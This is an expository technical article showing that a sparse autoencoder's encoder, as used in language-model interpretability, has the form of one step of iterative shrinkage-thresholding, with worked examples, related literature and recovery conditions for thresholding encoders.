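# The sparse autoencoder encoder as one step of iterative shrinkage-thresholding

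## What do a sparse autoencoder and iterative shrinkage-thresholding each compute?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers use SAEs to look for the concepts the larger model uses. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) is an older signal-processing method that approximates a signal by combining a few building blocks from a given set. The encoder of a basic SAE, which computes how much of each direction to use, has the same form as the first step of ISTA.

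### Features and overlap

As a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of n numbers, the activation vector x. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe this vector in terms of features, which are properties of the input, such as the text being in Arabic. Each feature has its own direction in the n-dimensional space of activations, and x is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of that feature. This hypothesis has a good deal of evidence behind it, but nobody has shown that it holds everywhere.

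A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than n features must give some of them directions that are not perpendicular. The number of almost perpendicular directions that can fit in the space grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues call representing more features than dimensions superposition, and they produced it in small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

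Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Take three feature directions in a plane, each of length one: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0.8, −0.6). Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, so that x = (1, 0). The natural measure of a feature is the dot product of x with its direction. Here the dot products are 1, 0.6 and 0.8, so features 2 and 3 seem to be present although they are not. Real networks have many more dimensions and much smaller overlaps. Sparsity also helps, because if each feature is rarely active, overlapping features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear function can filter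 out the small false responses.

### The sparse coding problem

Recovering the features from x means undoing this mixing. Put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, with n rows and m columns d_i of length one. The dictionary is overcomplete when m is greater than n. A code z is a list of m numbers, one for each column, and Dz is the activation vector that the code describes. Sparse coding is the search, for a given x and D, for the code that solves

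minimize F(z) = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m), with every z_i ≥ 0.

The squared term measures how far the reconstructed vector is from the actual one. The other term penalizes the total size of the code, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. An entry of z stays above zero only if it lowers the squared term by more than it adds to the penalty. The constraint z_i ≥ 0 expresses the assumption that a feature can be present or absent but not negatively present.

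In the three-direction example, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) both reproduce x exactly, because 0.6d₂ + 0.8d₃ = d₁. So does any weighted average of the two. All of these codes have zero squared error, but (1, 0, 0) has the smallest penalty because its entries sum to 1, compared with 1.4 for (0, 0.6, 0.8). The penalty also shrinks the code. With λ = 0.1 the best code is (0.9, 0, 0), because raising the first entry from 0.9 to 1 would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error term.

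If the columns of D were mutually perpendicular, we could solve for each entry of z separately, in closed form. When the columns overlap, the squared error contains a product z_i z_j d_iᵀd_j for every pair, so the best value of one entry depends on the values of the others. The textbook least-squares formula doesn't help either, because it requires inverting DᵀD, which has no inverse when m exceeds n. If we knew which entries were nonzero, we would usually only have to solve a small system of linear equations. Finding those entries is the hard part, because there are 2^m possible sets of them.

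Ideally, F would penalize the number of nonzero entries, but Bricken and colleagues point out that this exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. F penalizes the sum of the entries instead. This makes F convex, so a method that repeatedly steps downhill can reach the minimum without getting stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

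### Iterative shrinkage-thresholding

ISTA gets round the coupling between entries by solving an easier problem many times over. Let u be the current code and η a positive number, the step size. Add to F a quantity that vanishes at u:

G(z) = F(z) + ‖z − u‖²/(2η) − ½‖D(z − u)‖².

The subtracted term cancels every product z_i z_j between different entries, so G splits into m problems with one unknown each. Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, call such a function a surrogate. Solving the m small problems gives the new code, and the whole algorithm is this:

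1. Start with z = 0.
2. Take a gradient step: v = z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz).
3. Apply the soft threshold: z_i = max(0, v_i − ηλ) for every i.
4. Go back to 2, and stop when z no longer changes appreciably.

In the gradient step, x − Dz is the part of x that the current code z does not reconstruct. Multiplying by Dᵀ takes the dot product of this remainder with each column of D. The step raises an entry of z if its dot product is positive and lowers it if the dot product is negative, which means the code already has too much along that direction. The soft threshold then subtracts ηλ from every entry and sets any negative result to zero. This produces exact zeros, which a gradient step alone would almost never do.

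Most of the literature allows entries of either sign and uses a soft threshold that pulls both positive and negative numbers towards zero. Daubechies and colleagues note that one can add prior knowledge, such as positivity, by projecting onto the allowed set after each threshold. For nonnegative codes, this projection replaces negative entries with zero, which gives the one-sided rule in line 3.

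The step size η is limited by L, the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which is the largest value ‖Dz‖² can take for a code z of length one. If η is at most 1/L, the quantity added to F is never negative, so G lies on or above F everywhere and touches it at u. Minimizing G therefore cannot raise F. With a much larger step, this guarantee fails and the iteration can overshoot and diverge. If the columns of D are perpendicular, L = 1. For an overcomplete dictionary, L is at least m/n, because the eigenvalues of DᵀD add up to m and at most n of them are nonzero. A dictionary with eight times as many directions as dimensions therefore needs a step size of at most 1/8 for the guarantee to hold.

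The example has L = 2. With η = ½ and λ = 0.1, the first pass through the loop gives (0.45, 0.25, 0.35), which already fits x closely. Later passes mostly shift weight from d₂ and d₃ to d₁, by about 0.01 per pass. Entry 2 reaches zero at pass 42 and entry 3 at pass 46, after which entry 1 rises slightly to 0.9.

Daubechies and colleagues proved that the iteration converges to a minimizer of the objective from any starting point, even in infinite-dimensional spaces. They assumed a suitably rescaled D, which is equivalent to a small enough step. The minimizer is guaranteed to be unique if Dz = 0 only when z = 0. Overcomplete dictionaries never meet this condition, so the theorem does not rule out different starting points leading to different minimizers. The guarantee also covers only the objective. If D contains the wrong directions or λ is badly chosen, ISTA will still converge, but to a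 code that gives little information about the features.

Figueiredo and Nowak independently arrived at essentially the same iteration while working on image restoration. Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, trace it to optimization schemes of the late 1970s. They also show that the algorithm can be slow. Starting from zero with η = 1/L, after k steps F exceeds its minimum by at most L‖ẑ‖²/(2k), where ẑ is a minimizer, so ten times the accuracy can take ten times the steps.

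Their faster version, FISTA, applies the same lines 2 and 3 to a point a little beyond the latest code, in the direction of the last move. A fixed formula sets the distance, and the extra arithmetic is negligible. The bound becomes 2L‖ẑ‖²/(k + 1)², so ten times the accuracy takes only about three times the steps. When Beck and Teboulle sharpened a blurred photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, FISTA reached a lower objective in 100 steps (0.240) than ISTA did in 1,000 (0.245). FISTA's first step is identical to ISTA's because there is no earlier move to continue.

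### The sparse autoencoder

ISTA presupposes a dictionary. For a language model nobody has one, so the directions themselves must come from data, and an SAE learns them together with a quick way of computing codes. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an activation vector passes through these operations:

- subtract a bias: x̄ = x − b_d
- encode: z = ReLU(Wx̄ + b)
- decode: x̂ = Dz + b_d

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The encoder matrix W has m rows w_i of n numbers each, and b holds one bias per row. Each entry of z is a latent and has its own encoder row, bias and decoder column. The autoencoder subtracts the vector b_d before encoding and adds it back after decoding, so the latents only have to account for how the data varies around b_d. This vector starts at the geometric median of the data, a kind of centre point, and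 changes during training.

Training adjusts W, b, D and b_d together to make the following loss small on average over a large collection of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m).

Apart from scaling, this is the sparse coding objective for the shifted vector x̄, with the encoder's output in place of z. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the n entries of x and do not halve it, so multiplying their λ by n/2 gives the equivalent λ for the sparse coding problem. For their 512-dimensional activations, the factor is 256.

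They also fix every decoder column at length one. Otherwise, training could lengthen the columns and shrink the latents to match, which would push the penalty towards zero without changing the reconstruction or making the code any sparser.

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model. The dictionaries had 512 to 131,072 directions, and they examined the one with 4,096 directions most closely. They had tried classical dictionary-learning methods first, but preferred the autoencoder because it copes easily with very large datasets. They also worried that an iterative method might be too strong and recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE encoder resembles a layer of the model, so it should have about the same power to pick features out.

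ISTA computes the code for each activation vector x separately, using x, the dictionary D and the two settings λ and η. It carries nothing over from one vector to the next, and each further pass requires a multiplication by D and another by Dᵀ. A trained SAE multiplies by W once, adds a bias and applies ReLU. It doesn't use D to compute the code, and nothing in the equations requires W to resemble Dᵀ. Any relation between the two matrices comes from initialization and training.

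Statisticians call the SAE's approach amortized inference. Inference here means finding the code behind an observation. Training a single function to do this takes considerable computation, but the trained function then needs little computation for each new input. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, contrast SAEs with sparse coding in these terms, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as amortized sparse inference. According to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), amortization is most advantageous when the dataset is large and the dictionary highly overcomplete, as is normal with language models.

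Newer SAE designs also compute the code in one forward pass. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, list gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs alongside the ReLU original, which differ in the nonlinearity or in the training. With a single pass, the user loses the guarantee that the code minimizes F for the given vector. O'Neill and colleagues call an encoder's shortfall from that minimum the amortisation gap.

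## Why is one encoder pass the same as the first step of the algorithm?

ISTA starts from the code z = 0, which reconstructs nothing. The remainder x − Dz is then x itself, and the gradient step v = z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) reduces to

v = ηDᵀx.

Next comes the soft threshold, z_i = max(0, v_i − ηλ). The right-hand side is the ReLU of v_i − ηλ, so the code after the first pass is

z = ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ),

where every entry loses the same amount ηλ. The SAE's encoder computes ReLU(Wx̄ + b). The two formulas give the same code for every input if their parts match like this:

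| SAE encoder | First ISTA step |
|---|---|
| encoder row w_i | decoder column d_i times the step size η |
| bias b_i | −ηλ |
| ReLU | soft threshold for nonnegative codes |
| subtraction of b_d | centring of the data before coding |

In the example with three directions in a plane, η = ½ and λ = 0.1, the matching encoder has rows (0.5, 0), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.3), with a bias of −0.05 for each. For x = (1, 0) it outputs (0.45, 0.25, 0.35), which is the code ISTA reaches after one step.

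An SAE reconstructs x as Dz + b_d, so Dz only has to match x̄ = x − b_d, and ISTA on that problem takes dot products with x̄. Some SAEs don't subtract b_d before encoding. *Circuits Updates* (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them. These SAEs lose no expressive power, because W(x − b_d) + b equals Wx + (b − Wb_d), and training can learn b − Wb_d as a single bias. But that bias is the sum of a threshold and a correction for the centre of the data, and one has to separate the two before comparing the threshold with −ηλ.

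The step size η multiplies both terms inside the ReLU, so it can move outside: z = η·ReLU(Dᵀx − λ). Latent i is therefore active exactly when d_iᵀx is greater than λ, whatever the step size, and η only scales the active entries. But the scale affects how far the first step lowers the objective F. In the example, a step with η = ½ lowers F from 0.5 to 0.112, close to its minimum of 0.095. With η = 1 the same three latents are active, but the code is (0.9, 0.5, 0.7) and the reconstruction is (1.76, −0.02), almost twice x, so F only falls to 0.499. The three columns overlap, so each reconstructs part of the same vector, and their sum overshoots unless the step is small.

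### From a two-sided threshold to a ReLU

The match depends on the codes being nonnegative. If entries may have either sign, ISTA takes each entry v_i produced by the gradient step and finds the z_i that minimizes ½(z_i − v_i)² + ηλ|z_i|. The solution is v_i − ηλ if v_i is above ηλ, v_i + ηλ if v_i is below −ηλ, and zero in between. A single ReLU cannot produce this function because the graph slopes on both sides of its flat section, while a ReLU slopes on only one side.

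If z_i cannot be negative, |z_i| equals z_i. The derivative of the objective for z_i is then z_i − v_i + ηλ, which is zero at z_i = v_i − ηλ. If that value is negative, the minimum is at z_i = 0. The soft threshold therefore loses its negative branch and equals ReLU(v_i − ηλ). Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016) state this equality in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* and note that Fawzi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier.

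Papyan and colleagues also show that requiring codes to be nonnegative loses no generality if the dictionary can grow. Any signed code over D can be rewritten as a nonnegative code over the doubled dictionary [D, −D] by keeping the positive entries on D and moving the negative entries, with their signs flipped, to −D. An SAE therefore needs two latents for a pair of properties that the language model represents by opposite directions.

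The same formula can also be derived as a step of projected gradient descent. On nonnegative codes the penalty is linear, with slope λ in every entry, so one can take an ordinary gradient step on the whole of F and then replace negative entries with zero. Rolfe and LeCun (2013), in *Discriminative Recurrent Sparse Auto-Encoders*, point out that ISTA with nonnegative units is this same procedure. In this derivation, the bias −ηλ is the penalty's contribution to the gradient step.

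### What a trained encoder relaxes

In ISTA, D, λ and η determine every weight and threshold, whereas training can adjust each row and each bias of an SAE encoder separately. A slightly more general version of ISTA allows some of this freedom.

If the biases differ from latent to latent, the encoder behaves as though each latent had its own penalty λ_i. Papyan and colleagues regard this difference as minor, since the thresholding algorithm works equally well with a separate threshold for each entry. Separate penalties also have a statistical meaning. *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications* (Bowren, 2021) derives ReLU layers from nonnegative sparse coding with orthogonal basis functions and gives each coefficient its own exponential prior. Under such a prior, weak values of a feature are more probable than strong ones, and a large λ_i corresponds to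 a feature that is typically weak.

The length of an encoder row acts as a step size. If w_i = η_i d_i and b_i = −η_i λ_i, the encoder computes the first step of a version of ISTA in which each entry i has its own step size η_i. The descent guarantee still holds if the step sizes are small enough, for example when each 1/η_i is at least the sum of |d_iᵀd_j| over all j, including j = i. In the example, this allows step sizes of up to about 0.42, 0.62 and 0.55. The first is the smallest because d₁ overlaps with both of the other directions, while d₂ and d₃ are perpendicular to each other.

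When the decoder columns have length one, a trained latent whose encoder row is parallel to its decoder column has an implied penalty of λ_i = −b_i/‖w_i‖. Conerly and colleagues train without that constraint on length, then divide each decoder column by its length and multiply the corresponding encoder row and bias by the same length. This rescaling leaves every reconstruction unchanged.

ISTA measures feature i by the dot product of x with d_i, and no choice of penalties or step sizes changes the direction of d_i. If training turns the encoder row w_i away from that direction, the encoder no longer computes a first ISTA step for D. It could still be treated as a first step for a second dictionary, whose columns are the encoder rows scaled to length one. But the SAE decodes with D, so further ISTA steps with the second dictionary would improve a different reconstruction from the one the SAE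 produces.

It would be natural to expect that the λ in the training loss at least fixes the biases. *Sparse coding and network training* treat the threshold differently, however: *Towards Understanding Residual and Dilated Dense Neural Networks via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2019) describes it as a hyperparameter in the former, chosen in advance, and as a learned parameter in the latter. A short calculation gives the actual relation. Scale the training loss so that it is the average of F over the data, with the encoder's output as z. A small change in b_i changes z_i by the same amount on the inputs where latent i is active and has no effect on the others. When training has settled, the derivative with respect to b_i is zero, which means that

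average of d_iᵀ(x̄ − Dz) = λ,

where the average runs over the inputs on which latent i is active. The code that minimizes F satisfies the same equation for each input separately. The training penalty thus determines how much of x̄ the SAE leaves unreconstructed along d_i on average, and the bias takes whatever value produces that amount. Solving for it gives

b_i = −λ + average of (d_i − w_i)ᵀx̄ − average of Σ d_iᵀd_j z_j,

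where the sum runs over the other latents j. If the columns are perpendicular and w_i = d_i, both averages vanish and the bias is −λ, exactly as in ISTA with step size 1. If the columns overlap, the last term makes the bias partly a compensation for average interference.

The middle term is positive when the encoder row is shorter than the decoder column and the feature is present, so it can make the bias positive. A positive bias adds to the dot product instead of shrinking it, so the latent is active even when x̄ has no component along its row. In ISTA, the latent would have a negative penalty, a reward for being active, which the sparse coding problem does not allow.

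Unequal biases can still fit ISTA if the algorithm doesn't start at zero. From a fixed starting code u, the first gradient step gives ηDᵀx + (I − ηDᵀD)u, where I is the identity matrix. The second term is the same for every input, so it adds to the bias. Unequal biases could therefore reflect unequal penalties, a nonzero starting code, or both, and the encoder's formula is not enough to determine which.

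Biases need not start near −ηλ. Conerly and colleagues use a sample of the data to set each initial bias so that the latent is active on a fraction 10,000/m of the inputs. With m = 100,000 latents, each one starts out active on one input in ten. This choice is meant to avoid latents that never become active, and it does not depend on the sparsity penalty.

### Who made the identification

The one-step form appears in Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*. They wanted to compute sparse codes of images fast enough for real-time recognition, and they wrote ISTA as a repeated network layer:

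z ← h(W_e x + Sz), with W_e = ηDᵀ and S = I − ηDᵀD.

Here h is the two-sided soft threshold. The matrix S determines how each entry of the code affects the others. In the first pass, S multiplies a code of zeros, so only W_e and the threshold affect the result.

Gregor and LeCun's learned ISTA, or LISTA, keeps this layout but fixes the number of passes in advance and learns W_e, S and a separate threshold for each entry. Every pass uses the same W_e and S. They first computed the optimal code for each training image with a slower method, then trained the network to predict it, keeping the dictionary fixed. As a baseline, they trained a network with no passes through S. This network computes h(W_e x) and is an SAE encoder except that its codes can be negative.

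On image patches of 10 by 10 pixels, the trained baseline had a squared code error of 3.29 with 100 dictionary columns and 4.82 with 400. One iteration of FISTA, whose matrices come directly from the dictionary, had errors of 21 and 22 despite using more computation. Gregor and LeCun attribute such gains to the trained network only having to work on inputs like those it was trained on, while FISTA must work on any input. Scale probably explains part of the gap. With 400 columns in 100 dimensions, L is at least 4, so the prescribed step multiplies the dot products by at most a quarter, which makes the code far too small. The best single pass has the same form as ISTA's first step but uses quite different numbers.

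Gregor and LeCun also tested whether the soft threshold was the right nonlinearity. They replaced it with flexible functions whose shapes were learned while training the encoder to predict sparse codes. The learned functions were very close to the soft threshold, with slightly rounded corners, and their errors were only a little lower. This is useful evidence for the correspondence, because nobody had imposed that shape.

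The same paper gives a reason not to tie the encoder exclusively to ISTA. Coordinate descent, which updates one entry of the code at a time, also begins by computing Dᵀx. Thresholding that vector before any update gives the same one-pass encoder with step size 1, though the two algorithms differ in their later steps.

In 2012 Misha Denil and Nando de Freitas applied the idea to an encoder that nobody had designed as a sparse coding algorithm. Researchers in image classification had been getting surprisingly good results by taking dot products with a dictionary, subtracting a constant and replacing negative values with zero. Their paper, *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, showed that these features are an approximate solution to a nonnegative sparse coding problem.

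Rolfe and LeCun trained a ReLU autoencoder that starts from a zero code, repeats z ← ReLU(Ex + Sz − b), and then decodes with D. All its parameters are learned, and they show that it becomes nonnegative ISTA when E = ηDᵀ, S = I − ηDᵀD and b_i = ηλ. The conditions on E and b are the same as those for an SAE encoder, except that the SAE's bias has the opposite sign. They also proposed a simple measure of how far a unit is from ISTA, the angle between its encoder row and decoder column, which is zero under ISTA.

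They trained a network with 400 units and 11 passes on images of handwritten digits. When they trained it only for sparse reconstruction, the angles stayed small for all units. After further training to classify the digits, the units fell into two groups. Most had angles below 0.5 radians, a cosine of at least 0.88, and the connections among them matched the values predicted from ISTA. The others had larger angles and decoder columns that looked like whole digits. So a free encoder can stay close to its decoder under a reconstruction loss. But the dictionary was far from overcomplete, with 400 columns for 784 pixels, and the repeated passes through S could correct for interference that a single pass has to handle in the encoder row.

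Papyan and colleagues extended the identification to deep networks. They treat each layer's code as a signal with its own sparse code over the next layer's dictionary. Thresholding the dot products layer by layer then gives exactly the forward pass of a convolutional network. Their formula uses Dᵀ itself as the weights, with no step size. In *Deep Interpretable Non-Rigid Structure from Motion*, Kong and Lucey (2019) credit them with the one-step reading and state it in full, as a single ISTA iteration with step size 1, a threshold equal to the bias and a nonnegative code. ISTA's usual guarantee covers a step size of 1 only if L is no greater than 1. If the columns have unit length, this requires them to be perpendicular.

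More recent work builds the algorithm into networks on purpose. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) replaces one block in each layer of a language model with two steps of nonnegative ISTA, using a dictionary with four times as many columns as dimensions. Because the iteration starts from zero, the first step is ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ). *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), presents several standard architectures, including the transformer, as optimization algorithms with one layer per iteration.

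For SAEs on language models, Bricken and colleagues write more loosely that the autoencoder learns "an amortized, linear approximation to a multi-step, non linear sparse coding algorithm". "Linear" can only refer to the encoder before its ReLU. The sentence does not mention ISTA, and its claim is that the encoder approximates the algorithm's final result, averaged over the data, whereas the one-step reading is that the encoder has the form of the algorithm's first iteration. Gregor and LeCun's experiment shows the difference between these claims. Their trained single pass came much closer to the optimal code than FISTA's prescribed iteration did, and it did so by departing from the prescribed weights. Bricken and colleagues likewise use their description to explain why they do not force W to equal Dᵀ.

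### The same encoder as an exact denoiser

The formula ReLU(Wx + b) also has a reading in which nothing is approximate. In *Pivotal Auto-Encoder via Self-Normalizing ReLU*, Goldenstein, Sulam and Romano (2024) start from a transform model, which assumes that multiplying a clean signal by W gives a sparse vector directly. If the signal contains noise, Wx is this sparse vector plus an error. To remove the error, one solves

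minimize ½‖z − Wx‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m), with every z_i ≥ 0.

There is no dictionary between z and Wx, so the entries do not interact, and ReLU(Wx − λ) is the exact solution. The rows of W may point in any direction. The bias must be large enough to remove the noise. Goldenstein and colleagues consider this a weakness of ordinary sparse autoencoders, because a bias learned at one noise level is wrong at another. They propose an activation function whose threshold adapts to the noise.

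The two readings are closely related: with W = Dᵀ, the denoising problem is the one that Papyan and colleagues use to define their thresholding algorithm, and ISTA's first step is its exact solution multiplied by η. But the denoising problem may not be the right one for an SAE, because its exact solution can include false responses. In the three-direction example with λ = 0.1, the solution is (0.9, 0.5, 0.7), so the false responses of features 2 and 3 remain. Removing them would require λ to be at least 0.8, which would reduce the first feature's strength to 0.2 or less. False responses grow with the strength of the features that cause them, so a constant threshold high enough to remove them also weakens the real ones.

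The assumption that Wx is sparse is also hard to satisfy exactly when m is much larger than n. If every set of n rows of W is linearly independent, a nonzero vector can be perpendicular to at most n − 1 rows. For an SAE with 4,096 latents on 512-dimensional activations, Wx then has at least 3,585 nonzero entries for every nonzero input. At best, most of these entries are small, and the "noise" that the ReLU removes is mostly interference.

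The readings also differ in how the decoder relates to W. In the transform model, the decoder is the pseudoinverse of W, which recovers the signal from z by least squares. In the ISTA reading, the decoder D determines W. These agree if η = 1/L and DDᵀ is a multiple of the identity, meaning that the columns of D cover all directions evenly. An SAE learns D and W separately, and its loss compares x with the reconstruction from D. ISTA reduces this reconstruction error, while the denoising problem leaves it out. The transform reading restricts the directions of W's rows less than the ISTA reading does, but it doesn't explain why one direction should be better than another for a given D.

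### Other activation functions

A soft threshold selects features and shrinks them at once. It subtracts a fixed amount from every feature it keeps, so weak features lose a larger share. With a threshold of 0.1 and a step size of 1, a lone feature of strength 0.2 keeps half its strength, and one of strength 2 keeps 95%. Papyan and colleagues call this shrinkage an inherent limitation of the soft threshold, and it adds a term equal to the threshold to their bound on the code's error. The classical remedy is to use the soft threshold only to identify which entries are nonzero, then find their sizes by least squares.

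Training can partly compensate for the shrinkage by lengthening the encoder row. Suppose a feature of strength s appears alone and the latent outputs 1.3s − 0.3. This output is correct only at s = 1, since a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.35 and 2 becomes 2.3. The penalty in the loss also causes shrinkage. The condition on the bias derived above implies that a latent leaves an average of λ unreconstructed along its column, however long its row is.

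JumpReLU avoids the first kind of shrinkage. In the version used by Conerly and colleagues, it leaves a latent's input Wx + b unchanged if the input exceeds a learned positive threshold θ, and otherwise returns zero. With a bias of zero, it is a one-sided hard threshold. Hard thresholding belongs to a different sparse coding problem, in which the penalty is λ times the number of nonzero entries. Setting an entry to zero adds ½v_i² to the quantity being minimized, while setting it to v_i adds ηλ, so keeping v_i is better when it exceeds √(2ηλ). The encoder with W = ηDᵀ, b = 0 and θ = √(2ηλ) therefore computes the first step of iterative hard thresholding, the counterpart of ISTA for this penalty.

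Most of the one-step reading carries over, including the zero start and the transposed dictionary. But the new objective is not convex, so further steps may settle on a code that is only locally best. The step size also now affects which latents are active, because a latent is active only when d_iᵀx > √(2λ/η). In the example, η = ½ and λ = 0.1, so the dot product must exceed 0.63, and the code is (0.5, 0, 0.4). With a step size of 1, the threshold drops to 0.45 and all three latents are active.

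A trained JumpReLU latent usually falls between soft and hard thresholding because it has a bias as well as θ. If b = −0.2 and θ = 0.3, the latent is active when the dot product with its encoder row exceeds 0.5, and it outputs that dot product minus 0.2. The training loss also affects shrinkage. Conerly and colleagues replace the sum of the entries with a penalty that levels off as an entry grows, so it puts almost no pressure on strong features to shrink.

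Papyan and colleagues asked why networks use ReLU when hard thresholding has the better error bound, and suggested that the jump in hard thresholding would make training harder. A small change in the threshold θ usually doesn't change the output, so the ordinary gradient gives no information about where θ should be. Conerly and colleagues work around this with a straight-through estimator, which they take from Rajamanoharan and colleagues. During training, they replace the ordinary gradient with an artificial one for inputs within a set distance of the threshold.

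TopK encoders keep the k largest entries instead of applying a fixed threshold. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, derived this design from a variant of iterative hard thresholding that alternates between two operations. The first takes a gradient step from the current code and selects the positions of the k largest entries. The second finds the best values for those positions by least squares. Starting from a zero code, the first operation selects the k largest entries of Dᵀx. Their encoder does the same, with W = Dᵀ and a bias that only corrects for the mean of the data.

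A TopK encoder still chooses latents the way the algorithm does. Multiplying all the dot products by η does not change their order, so the step size does not affect the choice, and k takes over the role of λ. The values do not match, because the encoder outputs the dot products themselves and omits the least-squares step. Makhzani and Frey replace that step with training, which adjusts the weights of the k selected latents to reduce the reconstruction error. In the three-direction example, the encoder with k = 1 returns (1, 0, 0), which is exactly right and has no shrinkage. With k = 2 it returns (1, 0, 0.8), and the reconstruction overshoots to (1.64, −0.48). Least squares on the same two columns would have set the third entry to zero.

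## When does a single step find the right features?

Suppose an SAE has the correct dictionary D and a tied encoder, W = Dᵀ, and that the activation vector is x = Dz for a sparse, nonnegative code z. Leaving out the biases for now, the encoder computes

Dᵀx = DᵀDz = z + (DᵀD − I)z.

The first term is the code we want. The second contains only overlaps between different columns, because the columns have length one and the diagonal of DᵀD − I is therefore zero. For a single latent i, the formula is

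d_iᵀx = z_i + Σ d_iᵀd_j z_j,

where the sum runs over the other features j. This sum is the interference on latent i. If x contains noise e, the latent picks up d_iᵀe as well. Apart from noise and the shrinkage caused by the threshold, everything a single step gets wrong comes from the interference term.

Interference can activate a latent whose feature is absent, or push a latent below the threshold even though its feature is present. It also changes the values of correctly active latents. The first two errors are more serious, because least squares can correct the values once we know the support, the set of nonzero entries. Most theorems about thresholding therefore give conditions under which it finds the right support.

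### Two overlapping features

Take d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6, and let x = d₁, so that only feature 1 is present. The largest eigenvalue of DᵀD is 1.6, which allows a step size of η = 1/1.6 = 0.625. With λ = 0.1, ISTA produces these codes:

| Step | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.219 |
| 3 | 0.727 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.779 | 0.096 |
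| 8 | 0.887 | 0 |
| limit | 0.9 | 0 |

After one step latent 2 is active, although its feature is absent. In the second step, its value before the threshold is

v₂ = z₂ + η(d₂ᵀx − d₂ᵀd₁z₁ − z₂),

where z₁ and z₂ are now the values from step one. The term −ηd₂ᵀd₁z₁ suppresses latent 2. It equals −0.625 × 0.6 × 0.5625, or about −0.21, and without it latent 2 would have risen to 0.43. This is an instance of explaining away: latent 1 already accounts for part of x, so that part no longer counts as evidence for feature 2. In the first step z₁ is zero and the term vanishes, so a single step cannot explain anything away.

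A higher threshold would also have set latent 2 to zero. The dot products of x with the two columns are 1 and 0.6, so any threshold from 0.6 up to, but not including, 1 gives the right support. The same range works if only feature 2 is present, or if both features are present with strength 1. But if feature 1 appears alone with strength 2, the dot product for latent 2 is 1.2. A threshold high enough to set latent 2 to zero here would also do so when feature 2 appears alone with strength 1, where the dot product is only 1. No fixed threshold therefore gives the right support for both inputs. The correction in ISTA's second step grows with z₁, whereas an encoder bias is the same for every input.

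### A guarantee for every input

*Random Sampling of Sparse Trigonometric Polynomials II* gives a simple sufficient condition in one of its proofs. If the interference on every latent is smaller than half the magnitude of the weakest active feature, a threshold at half that magnitude separates active from inactive latents.

To turn this into a condition on the dictionary, let μ be the largest absolute overlap |d_iᵀd_j| between two different columns, called the mutual coherence. Suppose k features are active, with strengths between z_min and z_max. An inactive latent receives interference from k features, so its dot product is at most kμz_max. An active latent receives interference from the other k − 1, so its dot product is at least z_min − (k − 1)μz_max. One threshold separates the two groups if the second number is larger than the first, which means

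z_min > (2k − 1)μz_max.

When all active features have equal strength and μ = 0.1, the condition allows up to five of them. If their strength is 1, the dot products are at most 0.5 for inactive features and at least 0.6 for active ones, so the threshold can lie anywhere in between. If the strongest feature can be twice as strong as the weakest, the condition allows only two active features. At a ratio of ten it fails even for one, because a lone feature of strength 10 can produce a dot product of 1 for an inactive feature, which is as large as the dot product for an active feature of strength 1.

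Papyan and colleagues prove the same condition for hard and soft thresholding. In their version, noise of length at most ε adds 2ε to the right-hand side. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves a slightly stricter version, with 2k in place of 2k − 1, for a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest dot products. For this encoder, z_min and z_max only have to describe the features active on the same input, while an encoder with a fixed bias needs the condition to hold across all inputs.

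The encoder's simplicity does little to explain the small number of allowed features, because the standard guarantee for orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time and refits after each choice, is only slightly better. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) gives this guarantee as μ < 1/(2k − 1), which is exactly the one-step condition for features of equal strength. Unlike the one-step condition, it does not depend on the strength ratio. The paper also shows that unequal strengths help the iterative method, relaxing the requirement towards μ < 1/k if they decay fast enough. The iterative method can easily find a strong feature first and then remove its contribution, whereas in a single step that feature interferes with all the others at once.

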